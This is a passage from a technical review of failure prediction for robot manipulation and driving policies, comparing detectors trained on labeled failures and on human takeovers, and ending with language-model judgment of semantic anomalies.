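A monitor trained only on successes has to treat anything unusual as a sign of failure. A monitor trained on rollouts labeled as successes or failures can learn what separates the two. It can learn to ignore a new tablecloth if the policy sometimes succeeded with one, and to react to an off-center grasp, even in a familiar scene, if the nut often slipped after such a grasp. Farid and colleagues' crash predictor and Mahato and Ren's probe both learned this way, though the probe still gave several warnings per normal episode.

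The drawback appears when a new kind of failure occurs. Suppose a monitor scores each observation by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures:

| What happens | Distance from successes | Distance from failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nut slips, as in earlier recordings | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| A new tablecloth, and the nut goes on the peg | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| The nut jams in a way that no recording shows | 9 | 10 | −1 |

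With a threshold of 5, this monitor detects the slip and raises no alarm for the tablecloth, but it misses the jam. A monitor that used only the distance from successes would detect both failures but would also raise a false alarm for the tablecloth.

### SAFE and the failure zone

*SAFE* trains a single detector on many tasks so that it can also monitor tasks with no recorded failures. The detector takes as input the VLA's internal features from the last layer, just before the model turns them into actions.

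The idea came from a two-dimensional plot of these features for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Features from failed rollouts of different LIBERO tasks ended up in the same region, which *SAFE* calls the failure zone. In one rollout, the features entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

Failures on different tasks may fall in the same region of the plot simply because the robot fails in the same way. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable and the arm swings out of the camera's view, whatever the task. OpenVLA instead tends to freeze or shake in particular poses, and its failures formed small clusters scattered across the plot. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the plot did not separate failures from successes.

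SAFE has two variants. SAFE-MLP uses a small network g to give each step's features e a value between 0 and 1, and adds these values up:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total toward t in failed rollouts and toward 0 in successful ones. SAFE-LSTM uses a network with a memory, which outputs a single value between 0 and 1 based on all the features so far. Both variants treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including those before anything went wrong. The alarm threshold comes from successful rollouts, through a conformal band like the one in FAIL-Detect.

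For LIBERO, the team collected 50 rollouts of each of the benchmark's ten long tasks. They trained the detector on 210 rollouts from seven of the tasks and held out the other three. If those 210 rollouts failed at each policy's overall rate, about 97 would be failures for OpenVLA and about 31 for π0. The team also tested a reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real-robot tasks, and π0-FAST on 13 tasks with a real arm. The table gives AUROCs, with the simulated results averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark.

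| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In simulation, SAFE was barely better than a simple distance measure on seen tasks, but its advantage was larger on unseen tasks. On the real arm, however, SAFE-MLP lost most of its accuracy on unseen tasks.

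All five scores in this table used failure data, so the table does not show how much that data adds. The team adapted logpZO and random network distillation by training one model on successes and another on failures, then subtracting the second model's score from the first's. Park and colleagues did the same in their tests, including with the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores described earlier. SAFE's lead therefore shows that training a classifier makes better use of failures than subtracting scores this way.

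### ActProbe and the policy's commands

ActProbe, from Huang and colleagues, needs no access to the policy's internal features. Each time the policy plans, ActProbe computes two numbers from the action chunks:

- The consistency error is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of the old and new chunks.
- The magnitude is the square root of the sum of all squared values in the new chunk.

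The reasoning is that a robot making good progress tends to make small, smooth movements, while oversized corrections often come before a failure. For OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time, the consistency error compares successive actions instead.

Huang and colleagues describe ActProbe as a pure action-space detector, but it also takes as input the fraction of the time limit that has passed and an embedding of the written instruction, which sets the network's starting state. When they replaced the instruction with one from an unrelated group of tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.49 on tasks that involved opening something and from 0.82 to 0.40 on coffee-machine tasks.

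ActProbe was trained on up to 50 rollouts per task and tested on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a simulation of household tasks. The policies included GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. The table gives AUROCs for predictions on unseen tasks, made from only the first quarter of each rollout. STAC-Single compares the policy's successive plans without sampling extra ones, and it is not trained on failures.

| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single | logpZO |
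|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.68 | Not applicable | 0.53 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

ActProbe led SAFE-MLP by 9.0 percentage points on average, but by only about one point on seen tasks. The choice of signal may matter more than the failure labels here, because STAC-Single also beat SAFE-MLP in two of the three settings where STAC-Single applied.

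Huang and colleagues also report that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure becomes visible. They support this with example rollouts and the early AUROCs, but they did not mark when each failure began, so the share of alarms that came in time is unknown.

Results on a humanoid robot were less encouraging. ActProbe, trained and calibrated only in simulation, correctly classified 11 of 24 attempts to pick up an object, 12 with a pear and 12 with a milk carton. SAFE-MLP classified five correctly and STAC-Single one. But a monitor that always gave the more common outcome would have been right at least 12 times.

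ActProbe was more useful for training a policy by trial and error, where a false alarm wastes only one attempt. When Huang and colleagues ended flagged rollouts early, the policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps.

### Hide-and-Seek and the moment of failure

A robot may carry a carrot correctly for ten seconds before dropping it beside the bowl. SAFE and ActProbe label those ten seconds as failure, which makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. Marking the moment of failure by hand would solve this but takes time. Hide-and-Seek, the detector from Park and colleagues, instead uses the outcome of the whole rollout to learn when the failure begins.

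Its training has two parts. The first compares a failed rollout with a successful one. If F is the highest score in the failed rollout and S is the highest in the successful one, the loss is

max(0, m − F + S),

where m is a margin, set to 1 in the simulated tests. With F = 0.7 and S = 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training raises F and lowers S. The highest score can come at any step, so the carrot's safe journey does not have to count as failure. The second part finds the step where the failed rollout's score rises most sharply. It then pushes the average score after that step above the average before it.

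Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek with OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, and with π0.5 on both VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and a real arm. The table gives balanced accuracy first on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The version of logpZO again used failures.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.852 / 0.834 | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.658 / 0.545 |
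| π0, LIBERO | 0.885 / 0.892 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.786 / 0.681 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.856 / 0.713 | 0.788 / 0.641 | 0.618 / 0.674 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.966 / 0.914 | 0.992 / 0.797 | 0.699 / 0.660 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.968 / 0.972 | 0.784 / 0.878 | 0.895 / 0.837 |

Hide-and-Seek was the most accurate of the three in nine of the ten comparisons, but on unseen VLABench tasks a nearest-neighbor method that also used failures nearly matched it, with a score of 0.704. On the real arm, each result on an unseen task comes from 40 rollouts of a single task.

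The effect of the labels themselves is less clear. When Park and colleagues labeled every step of a failed rollout as failure but otherwise kept their setup the same, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0. Huang and colleagues found that labels that rose gradually during a failed rollout worked about as well as uniform ones.

### Compared with monitors that never saw a failure

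The fairest comparison is with monitors whose scores involve no training on failures. Most of these monitors in the studies measure how much the policy's sampled or successive actions disagree. The next table compares each paper's own detector with the best such monitor on unseen tasks.

| Source | Policy and benchmark | Measure | Learned from failures | Did not learn from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
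| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| *SAFE* | π0-FAST, LIBERO | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| *SAFE* | π0, LIBERO | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| *SAFE* | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Huang and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Early AUROC | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Huang and colleagues | GR00T, RoboCasa | Early AUROC | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, RoboCasa | Early AUROC | 0.72 | 0.71 |
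| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Park and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Park and colleagues | π0.5, VLABench | Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The seventh row comes from a separate test that included FIPER (Römer et al.), which uses only a few successful rollouts. ActProbe gained just one percentage point there from learning from failures. But FIPER, like most of the monitors in the last column, has to sample many plans at each step, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond. For a large VLA, failure data can therefore save computing time even when it adds little accuracy.

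The comparison provides less evidence about novelty scores. Only Huang and colleagues appear to have used logpZO in its original form, which is trained on successes alone, and they fitted it to actions instead of observations. On unseen tasks, it averaged 0.61, compared with 0.74 for ActProbe.

Liu and colleagues found smaller differences. They trained several monitors on seven LIBERO tasks and tested them on the other three, where all performed similarly.

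### Can a classifier succeed by telling the time?

LIBERO's simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds but lets a failed rollout run to the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a score equal to the elapsed time would therefore detect these failures perfectly. To prevent this, its LIBERO results use only the part of each rollout up to the length of the shortest rollout for that task.

ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, its AUROC was 0.99 over whole rollouts and 0.74 over their first quarter. Much of this difference could come from the elapsed-time input, although real evidence of failure also builds up over time.

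Park and colleagues report no trimming of this kind, but two results suggest that Hide-and-Seek's score reflects more than elapsed time. Its alarms came before the annotated start of the failure on average, by 2 to 8 percent of the rollout's length. SAFE-MLP's alarms on unseen OpenVLA tasks came 27 percent after it. In a second experiment, they sampled several action chunks from π0 at each step and executed the one with the lowest failure score, and the success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. A score based only on elapsed time would be the same for every candidate, so it could not have produced this improvement.

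A classifier can also predict failures by recognizing which task the robot is doing, because some tasks fail more often than others. In SimplerEnv, the policy succeeded in 40 to 80 percent of rollouts on one robot's four tasks and in 43 to 88 percent on the other robot's four. If rollouts were pooled across each robot's tasks, a score equal to each task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.69 for the first robot and 0.73 for the second, even though it could not distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This shortcut may also explain some very early alarms. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved.

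SAFE's real-arm test rules out both shortcuts because each task had 30 successes, 30 failures and a fixed rollout length. Its AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks may therefore be a more realistic estimate than the higher figures from simulation. However, the detector's score could still reflect the finished task at the end of a successful rollout, so the AUROC measures detection more than prediction.

### Warnings before the failure

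*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested several detectors to see whether their alarms came in time. Gemini, a vision-language model, labeled videos of failed rollouts with the moment when the mistake that caused the failure became apparent. An alarm counted only if it came at or before that moment.

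They also built a detector, VLA-TuG, and trained it only on the steps before the failure. They reasoned that later steps would teach it to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than attempts that are about to fail.

The table shows results for GR00T on LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO. Each figure is the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random would score at most 20. The second column covers tasks that combined familiar parts in new ways. The third covers tasks that required a skill absent from training, such as stacking or pushing a button.

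| Monitor | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| STAC | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, with failures | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| ActProbe | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |

Failure data clearly helped the first three monitors, which all did better than STAC. It didn't help the Mahalanobis distance on new combinations or new skills, even though that score reached 64 to 71 on familiar tasks. ActProbe did no better than random on two of the three tests. Podolinsky and colleagues trained it with its published recipe, so their results probably differ from Huang and colleagues' because of the stricter measure and the different benchmark. Each group also found its own detector best overall, which is a reason to wait for an independent test.

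### New tasks and new kinds of failure

A detector's success on a new task does not show that it can recognize a new kind of failure. A robot can miss its grasp on a carrot, a cup or a nut, and a detector that has learned what a missed grasp looks like may recognize all three. The new-skill test comes closer to testing this, because new skills can fail in new ways, but Podolinsky and colleagues held out skills, not kinds of failure.

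The mix of failures varies greatly between settings. In their data, 37 percent of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X involved the wrong object. None of π0.5's failures did on ordinary LIBERO tasks, some of which had a partly blocked camera. On a real arm, 57 percent of GR00T's failures were missed grasps and 1 percent involved the wrong object. A detector trained on the real-arm data would have had about three examples of wrong-object failures, the most common kind on LIBERO-X.

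A direct test would remove one type of failure, such as dropped objects, from the training data of all tasks and then measure how many of those failures the detector caught. Podolinsky and colleagues have released 3,180 simulated rollouts with ten labeled types of failure, which would make this test possible. The test should include a monitor trained only on successes, since it might do better than the detector on failures of a type missing from the detector's training data.

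### What the failures cost

Failures are harder to collect than to label. A simulator records success automatically, and Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per failed rollout for Gemini's annotations. A person taking over from a robot also provides a label. SAFE's real-arm data contain 390 failures, 30 for each task. Park and colleagues needed fewer, training on about 28 failures for the cube tasks and 26 for the kitchen tasks.

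The rarity of failures also affects which failures are recorded. SAFE left out one SimplerEnv task because the policy succeeded in 98 percent of attempts. Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO rollouts to obtain enough failures, so their detectors partly learned from failures that might not occur in normal use.

A detector's performance may depend on how much of each failure is recorded, not only on the number of failures. Ahmed and colleagues trained monitors for two real-robot tasks on at most 11 and 14 failures, and the monitors reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, respectively. The same kind of monitor reached 0.86 to 1.00 with equally few simulated rollouts of OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of each failure the recordings contain. On the real robot, an operator stopped failing attempts early, so the recordings included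 only about two seconds after the failure began. This also suggests that high scores in simulation depend partly on long recordings of robots that have already failed.

Failures recorded from one policy are still somewhat useful for predicting the failures of another. Liu and colleagues' monitor, which does not use the policy's internal features, had a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.75 on π0 after training on OpenVLA, compared with 0.78 after training on π0. On OpenVLA, its accuracy was 0.63 after training on π0, compared with 0.70 after training on OpenVLA. ActProbe, trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5, had early AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.70.

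Labeled failures also make it possible to limit missed failures, which conformal prediction on successes cannot do. Podolinsky and colleagues search for a threshold that, with 90 percent confidence, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α and catches at least a share β of failures in time. If the data cannot support both targets, the method returns no threshold. With 92 to 120 failures for calibration, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for most targets. When it returned a threshold, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of the runs that returned a threshold, depending on the target.

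If a fraction q of rollouts fail, the two targets also imply a minimum share of alarms that are correct:

qβ / [qβ + (1 − q)α].

For Podolinsky and colleagues, this minimum was between 58 and 71 percent. But GR00T failed in 58 percent of their LIBERO-X rollouts, so a monitor that flagged every rollout would have been right 58 percent of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives 71 percent if half of rollouts fail, but 12 percent if one in 20 does.

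## Can failure predictors be learned from human takeovers?

A failure predictor can be learned from human takeovers, but it predicts when a supervisor would step in, which is not always when the robot would fail. Takeovers take little effort to collect, and monitors trained on them have helped robots and supervisors complete more tasks together. But each takeover reflects the supervisor's caution and reaction time, and it prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done if left alone.

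### How a takeover becomes a label

Many robots work under supervision at first. A person watches, takes the controls when something looks wrong, corrects the problem and hands control back. What the robot was doing just before the takeover worried the supervisor, so those moments can serve as training examples of risk. Nobody has to let the robot fail or label videos afterwards to get them.

The same recording can improve the policy. Moletta and colleagues save the observations just before each takeover together with the correction that follows. With a camera on the robot's arm, a policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers put a pen in a box in all ten trials, while one trained on 40 full demonstrations succeeded in six.

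### Earlier work on driving

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used takeovers to set an alarm threshold. Their method is a version of DAgger in which a human driver decides when to take over from a learned driving policy. The policy is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs differ. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the steering and speed commands across the networks, then

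doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

The system records the doubt at each takeover. It sets the threshold to the average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers, because by then the policy resembles the finished one.

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold against driving outcomes on a simulated road with parked cars. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when it started from positions where doubt was below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometer when it started from positions above it.

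Doubt is still close to a novelty score, since the networks' outputs should differ most where training data is scarce. The average doubt at takeovers is also a lenient threshold. If the doubt at four takeovers was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, and the first two would have happened without an alarm.

Later studies trained classifiers to predict disengagements, the moments when an automated car returns control to its driver. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a network on three months of recordings from BMW research vehicles. It learned from up to ten seconds of data before each disengagement, including the car's state and the number of objects the car had detected. The network predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy. A follow-up with about 2,500 takeovers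 exceeded 85 percent, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021).

Because takeovers are rare on the road, most alarms could still be false. If one ten-second stretch in 1,000 ends in a takeover, and the classifier is right 85 percent of the time both for stretches that end in a takeover and for those that don't, about one alarm in 180 will be correct.

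The meaning of a disengagement also varies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the car triggers after detecting a problem, from active ones, which the driver triggers. The Munich data include both, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict when the car's own safety system will disengage.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a predictor on the differences between a driving model's planned maneuvers and what human drivers did, without using takeovers. But a model can differ from a human driver and still drive safely.

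### A monitor that checks imagined futures

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, brought takeover labels to robot arms. Their monitor uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts how the robot's next action will change the situation. It works with observation embeddings instead of images, which makes prediction fast enough to try many possible futures:

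1. An encoder computes the current embedding.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the dynamics model predicts the next embedding. Ten repetitions give one imagined future, and the monitor samples 200 of them.
3. The monitor measures how far the imagined states lie from the nearest demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, it calls the supervisor.
4. Otherwise, a classifier estimates the risk of failure in each future. The monitor calls the supervisor if the average risk exceeds 0.6 at five of the last ten steps.

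The classifier learns to distinguish normal autonomous states, states under human control, and states just before a takeover, which count as failures. Liu, Dass and colleagues separate human control from failure because the two often look alike. For example, a gripper may be beside the nut because the policy is making a mistake or because a person is correcting one.

The warning time depends on how many steps before a takeover count as failure. If 20 steps count, a classifier that looks ten steps ahead could predict failure 30 steps before the takeover, and the five-step rule would delay the warning by four steps. At 20 steps per second, the supervisor would get 1.3 seconds of warning.

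On four test tasks, a person watched the entire first round because there were no takeovers to learn from yet. In the next two rounds, the person watched only when the monitor alerted them. Liu, Dass and colleagues retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data after each round. The table shows the percentage of attempts that the robot and supervisor completed together. ThriftyDAgger also combines novelty with a risk estimate, but learns that estimate from extra rollouts in which the robot may fail.

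| Task | Takeover-trained monitor, round 2 | Takeover-trained monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut, simulated | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading, simulated | 93.2 | 98.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Packing coffee pods, real | 83.5 | 92.5 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Assembling gears, real | 80.0 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

The number of takeovers was about the same for both methods, so the new monitor's better results did not come simply from more human help. But these figures do not isolate the quality of its warnings. The two methods collected different data, partly because one had a fully supervised first round, so the new system may also have had a better policy.

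A separate test compared the monitor's warnings with the takeovers of a person who watched everything. The score was the number of steps that both the monitor and the person marked as risky, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the three baselines scored between 0.04 and 0.20. If the monitor and the person marked the same number of steps, a score of 0.32 means that each marked just under half of the steps the other marked.

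This test measures agreement with the supervisor, not whether the robot would have failed. It can also penalize a useful early warning, because a warning that ends before the supervisor's risky period begins counts as no agreement.

In the two simulated tasks, combining the distance check with the classifier worked better than using either alone. The distance check detected broadly unfamiliar situations, while the classifier detected small errors at critical moments, such as a slight misalignment above a hole.

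### A classifier beside a novelty detector

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended the approach to many tasks. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, uses one world model for all tasks. The world model is a network that learns to predict future images from past images alone, whereas the earlier dynamics model also used the robot's planned action.

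Two detectors run on the predicted futures. One is a per-task failure classifier, again trained on the moments before takeovers. The other is a cluster-based novelty detector like the PCA-kmeans baseline. An alarm from either alerts the supervisor.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues had a person supervise complete rollouts, then ran each detector on the recordings. The table shows how well the alarms covered the person's takeovers, in percent.

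| Simulated task | Novelty detector | Failure classifier | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug in a coffee machine | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Opening a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 |

If these figures are the share of takeover moments that raised an alarm, the classifier caught an average of 27 percent that the novelty detector missed. The novelty detector caught 15 percent that the classifier missed, and both missed 26 percent. On the tap task, most takeovers happened in situations that looked familiar, and the two detectors together missed more than half of all takeovers.

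Adding a detector can never lower the combined figure, and the table does not show how many extra false alarms the novelty detector caused.

Takeovers also set the threshold of the novelty detector. Let r be the share of time during which the robot worked without human control. The detector flags a state if its distance from the nearest cluster exceeds the θth percentile of distances in recorded data, where

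θ = 95.2 − 17.7e^(−3.2r).

Liu, Zhang and colleagues print the formula with the share of human control in place of r, but they presumably meant r, because the printed version would make the detector stricter as the policy improves, contrary to their description. If the robot worked alone 90 percent of the time, θ is 94.2, so the detector would flag about 6 percent of states like those in the recorded data. If a more cautious supervisor left the robot in control only half the time, the detector would flag about 8 percent. How readily the supervisor takes over therefore affects the novelty detector as well as the failure classifier.

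Over three rounds, the policy's success rate without help rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on the real robot. With supervision, the system succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on average.

### What a takeover hides

When a supervisor takes over, nobody sees how the robot's attempt would have ended, so the outcome is censored in the statistical sense. For example, if the supervisor straightens the gripper, nobody learns whether the nut would have slipped.

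People also take over for reasons other than danger. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some drivers took over because they were tired or in a hurry, because they enjoyed driving, because the car's behavior embarrassed them in front of other drivers, or because a passenger felt uncomfortable.

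Even professional test drivers may follow different rules for when to take over. According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), no accepted standard specifies when a disengagement should occur, and manufacturers do not publish their own definitions. The robot-arm studies involved too few people to show how much supervisors differ. Liu, Dass and colleagues used one person per task, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues had five operators in total.

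Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to remove takeovers that had nothing to do with the driving policy. Their method searches backwards from a takeover for a nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian whose movement would have been very unlikely given the policy's earlier experience. If it finds none, it discards the takeover. They tested it on 2,400 frames from normal driving, used as a stand-in for unrelated takeovers, and it correctly found no cause in 92.5 percent of them.

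This is a novelty test, so it discards takeovers that follow a mistake in ordinary traffic. Those may be the most valuable examples for a failure predictor, because a novelty detector cannot supply them.

### How a cautious supervisor causes false alarms

Suppose the nut policy makes 100 grasps, some of them off-center. The table uses made-up numbers to show how many nuts would slip if nobody intervened, and how often a cautious supervisor takes over.

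| Distance off-center | Grasps | Nuts that would slip | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mm | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–3 mm | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| 4–5 mm | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 mm or more | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A simple predictor learns the share of bad outcomes in each row and warns when that share exceeds 60 percent. When trained on the slips, it warns at 4 mm or more. It gives 15 warnings, 12 of them correct, and misses four slips.

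If the predictor learns from the takeovers instead, it also warns at 2–3 mm, because the supervisor took over in 80 percent of those grasps. It gives 40 warnings and misses only one slip, but 25 of the warnings are false, so it would interrupt 30 percent of the 84 grasps that would have succeeded.

Testing the predictor against the supervisor's own takeovers would hide this problem. The predictor flags all 35 takeovers, and 35 of its 40 warnings match one, so it would look almost perfect. A predictor trained on a more relaxed supervisor, who waited until 6 mm to take over, would make the opposite error, giving only five warnings and missing 11 slips.

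Caution can be reasonable, since breaking a glass may be worse than several unnecessary takeovers. But an engineer can account for that by lowering the alarm threshold, and can raise it later if the robot handles plastic cups instead. If the labels already reflect the caution, a predictor trained on them cannot distinguish a likely failure from an unlikely but more serious one.

The bias can also reinforce itself, because after the first round the supervisor in both robot-arm systems watches only when the monitor calls. More calls at 2–3 mm give the supervisor more chances to take over there, which adds more labels of the same kind. If the monitor doesn't call, nobody takes over, so the labeling rule counts the robot's actions as normal even if the nut slips. The separate novelty detector helps because it can call the supervisor to situations that the classifier has not learned to recognize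 as risky.

### Late reactions and outdated labels

A supervisor who reacts late shifts the label away from the original mistake. In the earlier nut timeline, the gripper closed off-center at step 96 and the nut slipped at step 140. If the supervisor takes over at the slip and the label covers the previous 20 steps, the label starts at step 120. The bad grasp at step 96 counts as normal behavior, and the predictor learns to warn only once the nut is about to slip. Kelly and colleagues advise against using their method when the supervisor cannot recognize danger and react quickly.

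Labeling a longer period helps only partly, because it may include many harmless actions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that timing matters when a driving policy learns from takeovers. They retrained the policy in simulations that began either when the driver took over or at different points before that. Starting at the takeover brought almost no improvement. In tests with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road, the policy retrained from a random earlier point got the car stuck in 39 percent of cases and passed 49 percent without a collision. The policy retrained from the starting point that their method chose passed 82 percent without a collision.

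Labels also become outdated as the policy improves. If the policy has learned to center its grasps, labels from old takeovers train the predictor on errors that now rarely happen. Liu, Dass and colleagues keep the labels from every round, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues update their classifier with only the latest ones. Using only new labels keeps the classifier current but leaves it with fewer examples. With 60 real rollouts per task in each round, a takeover rate of 30 percent would provide 18 examples, but only three once the rate fell to 5 percent.

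### Newer systems and the missing outcome

Several recent systems still learn from supervised work but no longer treat the takeover itself as the failure label. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function, a network that estimates how close the robot is to completing its task. The network learned from demonstrations, autonomous attempts and attempts with human corrections, using the final outcome of each attempt. In one recording, its estimate fell when the robot made a mistake. The system uses these estimates to improve the policy, and the full method roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

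Outcome labels have the opposite problem when a person rescues the robot and the attempt succeeds. They make the robot appear to have been doing well before the takeover, whereas a takeover label would mark the same moments as failure. Neither label shows how the policy would have done without help.

*DistAL* (2026) trains a value function without outcome labels, using distance from the policy's training data as the reward. This helped most on tasks where success and failure look different, so the method has some of the same limits as a novelty score. *OopsieRecover* (2026) records the type of correction and a description of it with each takeover. It uses this information to teach corrections, but similar notes could help engineers distinguish takeovers caused by a bad grasp from those caused by an impatient supervisor.

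Later work has reused the design from Liu, Dass and colleagues more than their labels. The forward-looking monitor from Liu, Qing and colleagues works in a similar way but learns from completed rollouts instead of takeovers.

In simulation, researchers could estimate what would have happened without a takeover by restarting the policy several times from that moment, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did from their saved states. If the policy failed in three of 16 restarts, the estimated risk at the takeover would be 19 percent, and labeling it a certain failure would be badly wrong. On a real robot, supervisors could choose not to intervene in a random sample of cases where a failure would do no harm, such as dropping a nut. They could not safely do this when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

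## Can a language model judge whether an anomaly matters to the task?

A language model can often tell a dangerous anomaly from a harmless one, but it is much worse at predicting whether an anomaly will make a particular policy fail. If a delivery drone has no recordings of an airliner on a known flight path or of a burning rooftop, a novelty score may be equally high for both. Only the fire calls for a change of plan when the drone is about to land on that roof. Telling them apart takes general knowledge about planes, fires and landing, which is in a language model's training text but not in the drone's recordings.

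### Familiar things in a strange combination

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines a semantic anomaly as an observation that combines familiar things in a way that misleads the robot. Its examples are a Tesla whose autopilot disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and another Tesla that braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars recognized the objects correctly, and such objects are common in training data, but the context was unusual.

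Twice a second, the monitor's object detector lists in text what the camera shows, such as a traffic light on a truck. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then answers four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe maneuver.

In simulated drives, the monitor caught 92 percent of the anomalies and raised false alarms in 22 percent of the moments without an anomaly. A Mahalanobis-distance novelty score had nearly the same false-alarm rate but caught only 48 percent. The scoring was generous, because a single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch. But many of the errors began with the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that were not there. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied a correct list of objects, the language model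 caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

A monitor that receives only a list of objects cannot check the list for errors. The language model caught 9 percent of the object detector's mistakes, while a method that measures the detector's uncertainty caught 80 percent with a similar number of false alarms.

### A confusing object and a confused policy

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether the language model could predict the failures of a learned policy. In 500 simulated rollouts, a robot arm had to put colored blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. In half of the rollouts, the extra object looked similar to a block or a bowl. One example was a spatula with a square purple head, placed next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86 percent of these lookalikes and 16 percent of the other objects, so its flags largely matched the researchers'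 own judgment. The baseline, an autoencoder that scores an image's novelty by how badly it reconstructs the image, flagged 51 percent of the lookalikes and 24 percent of the other objects.

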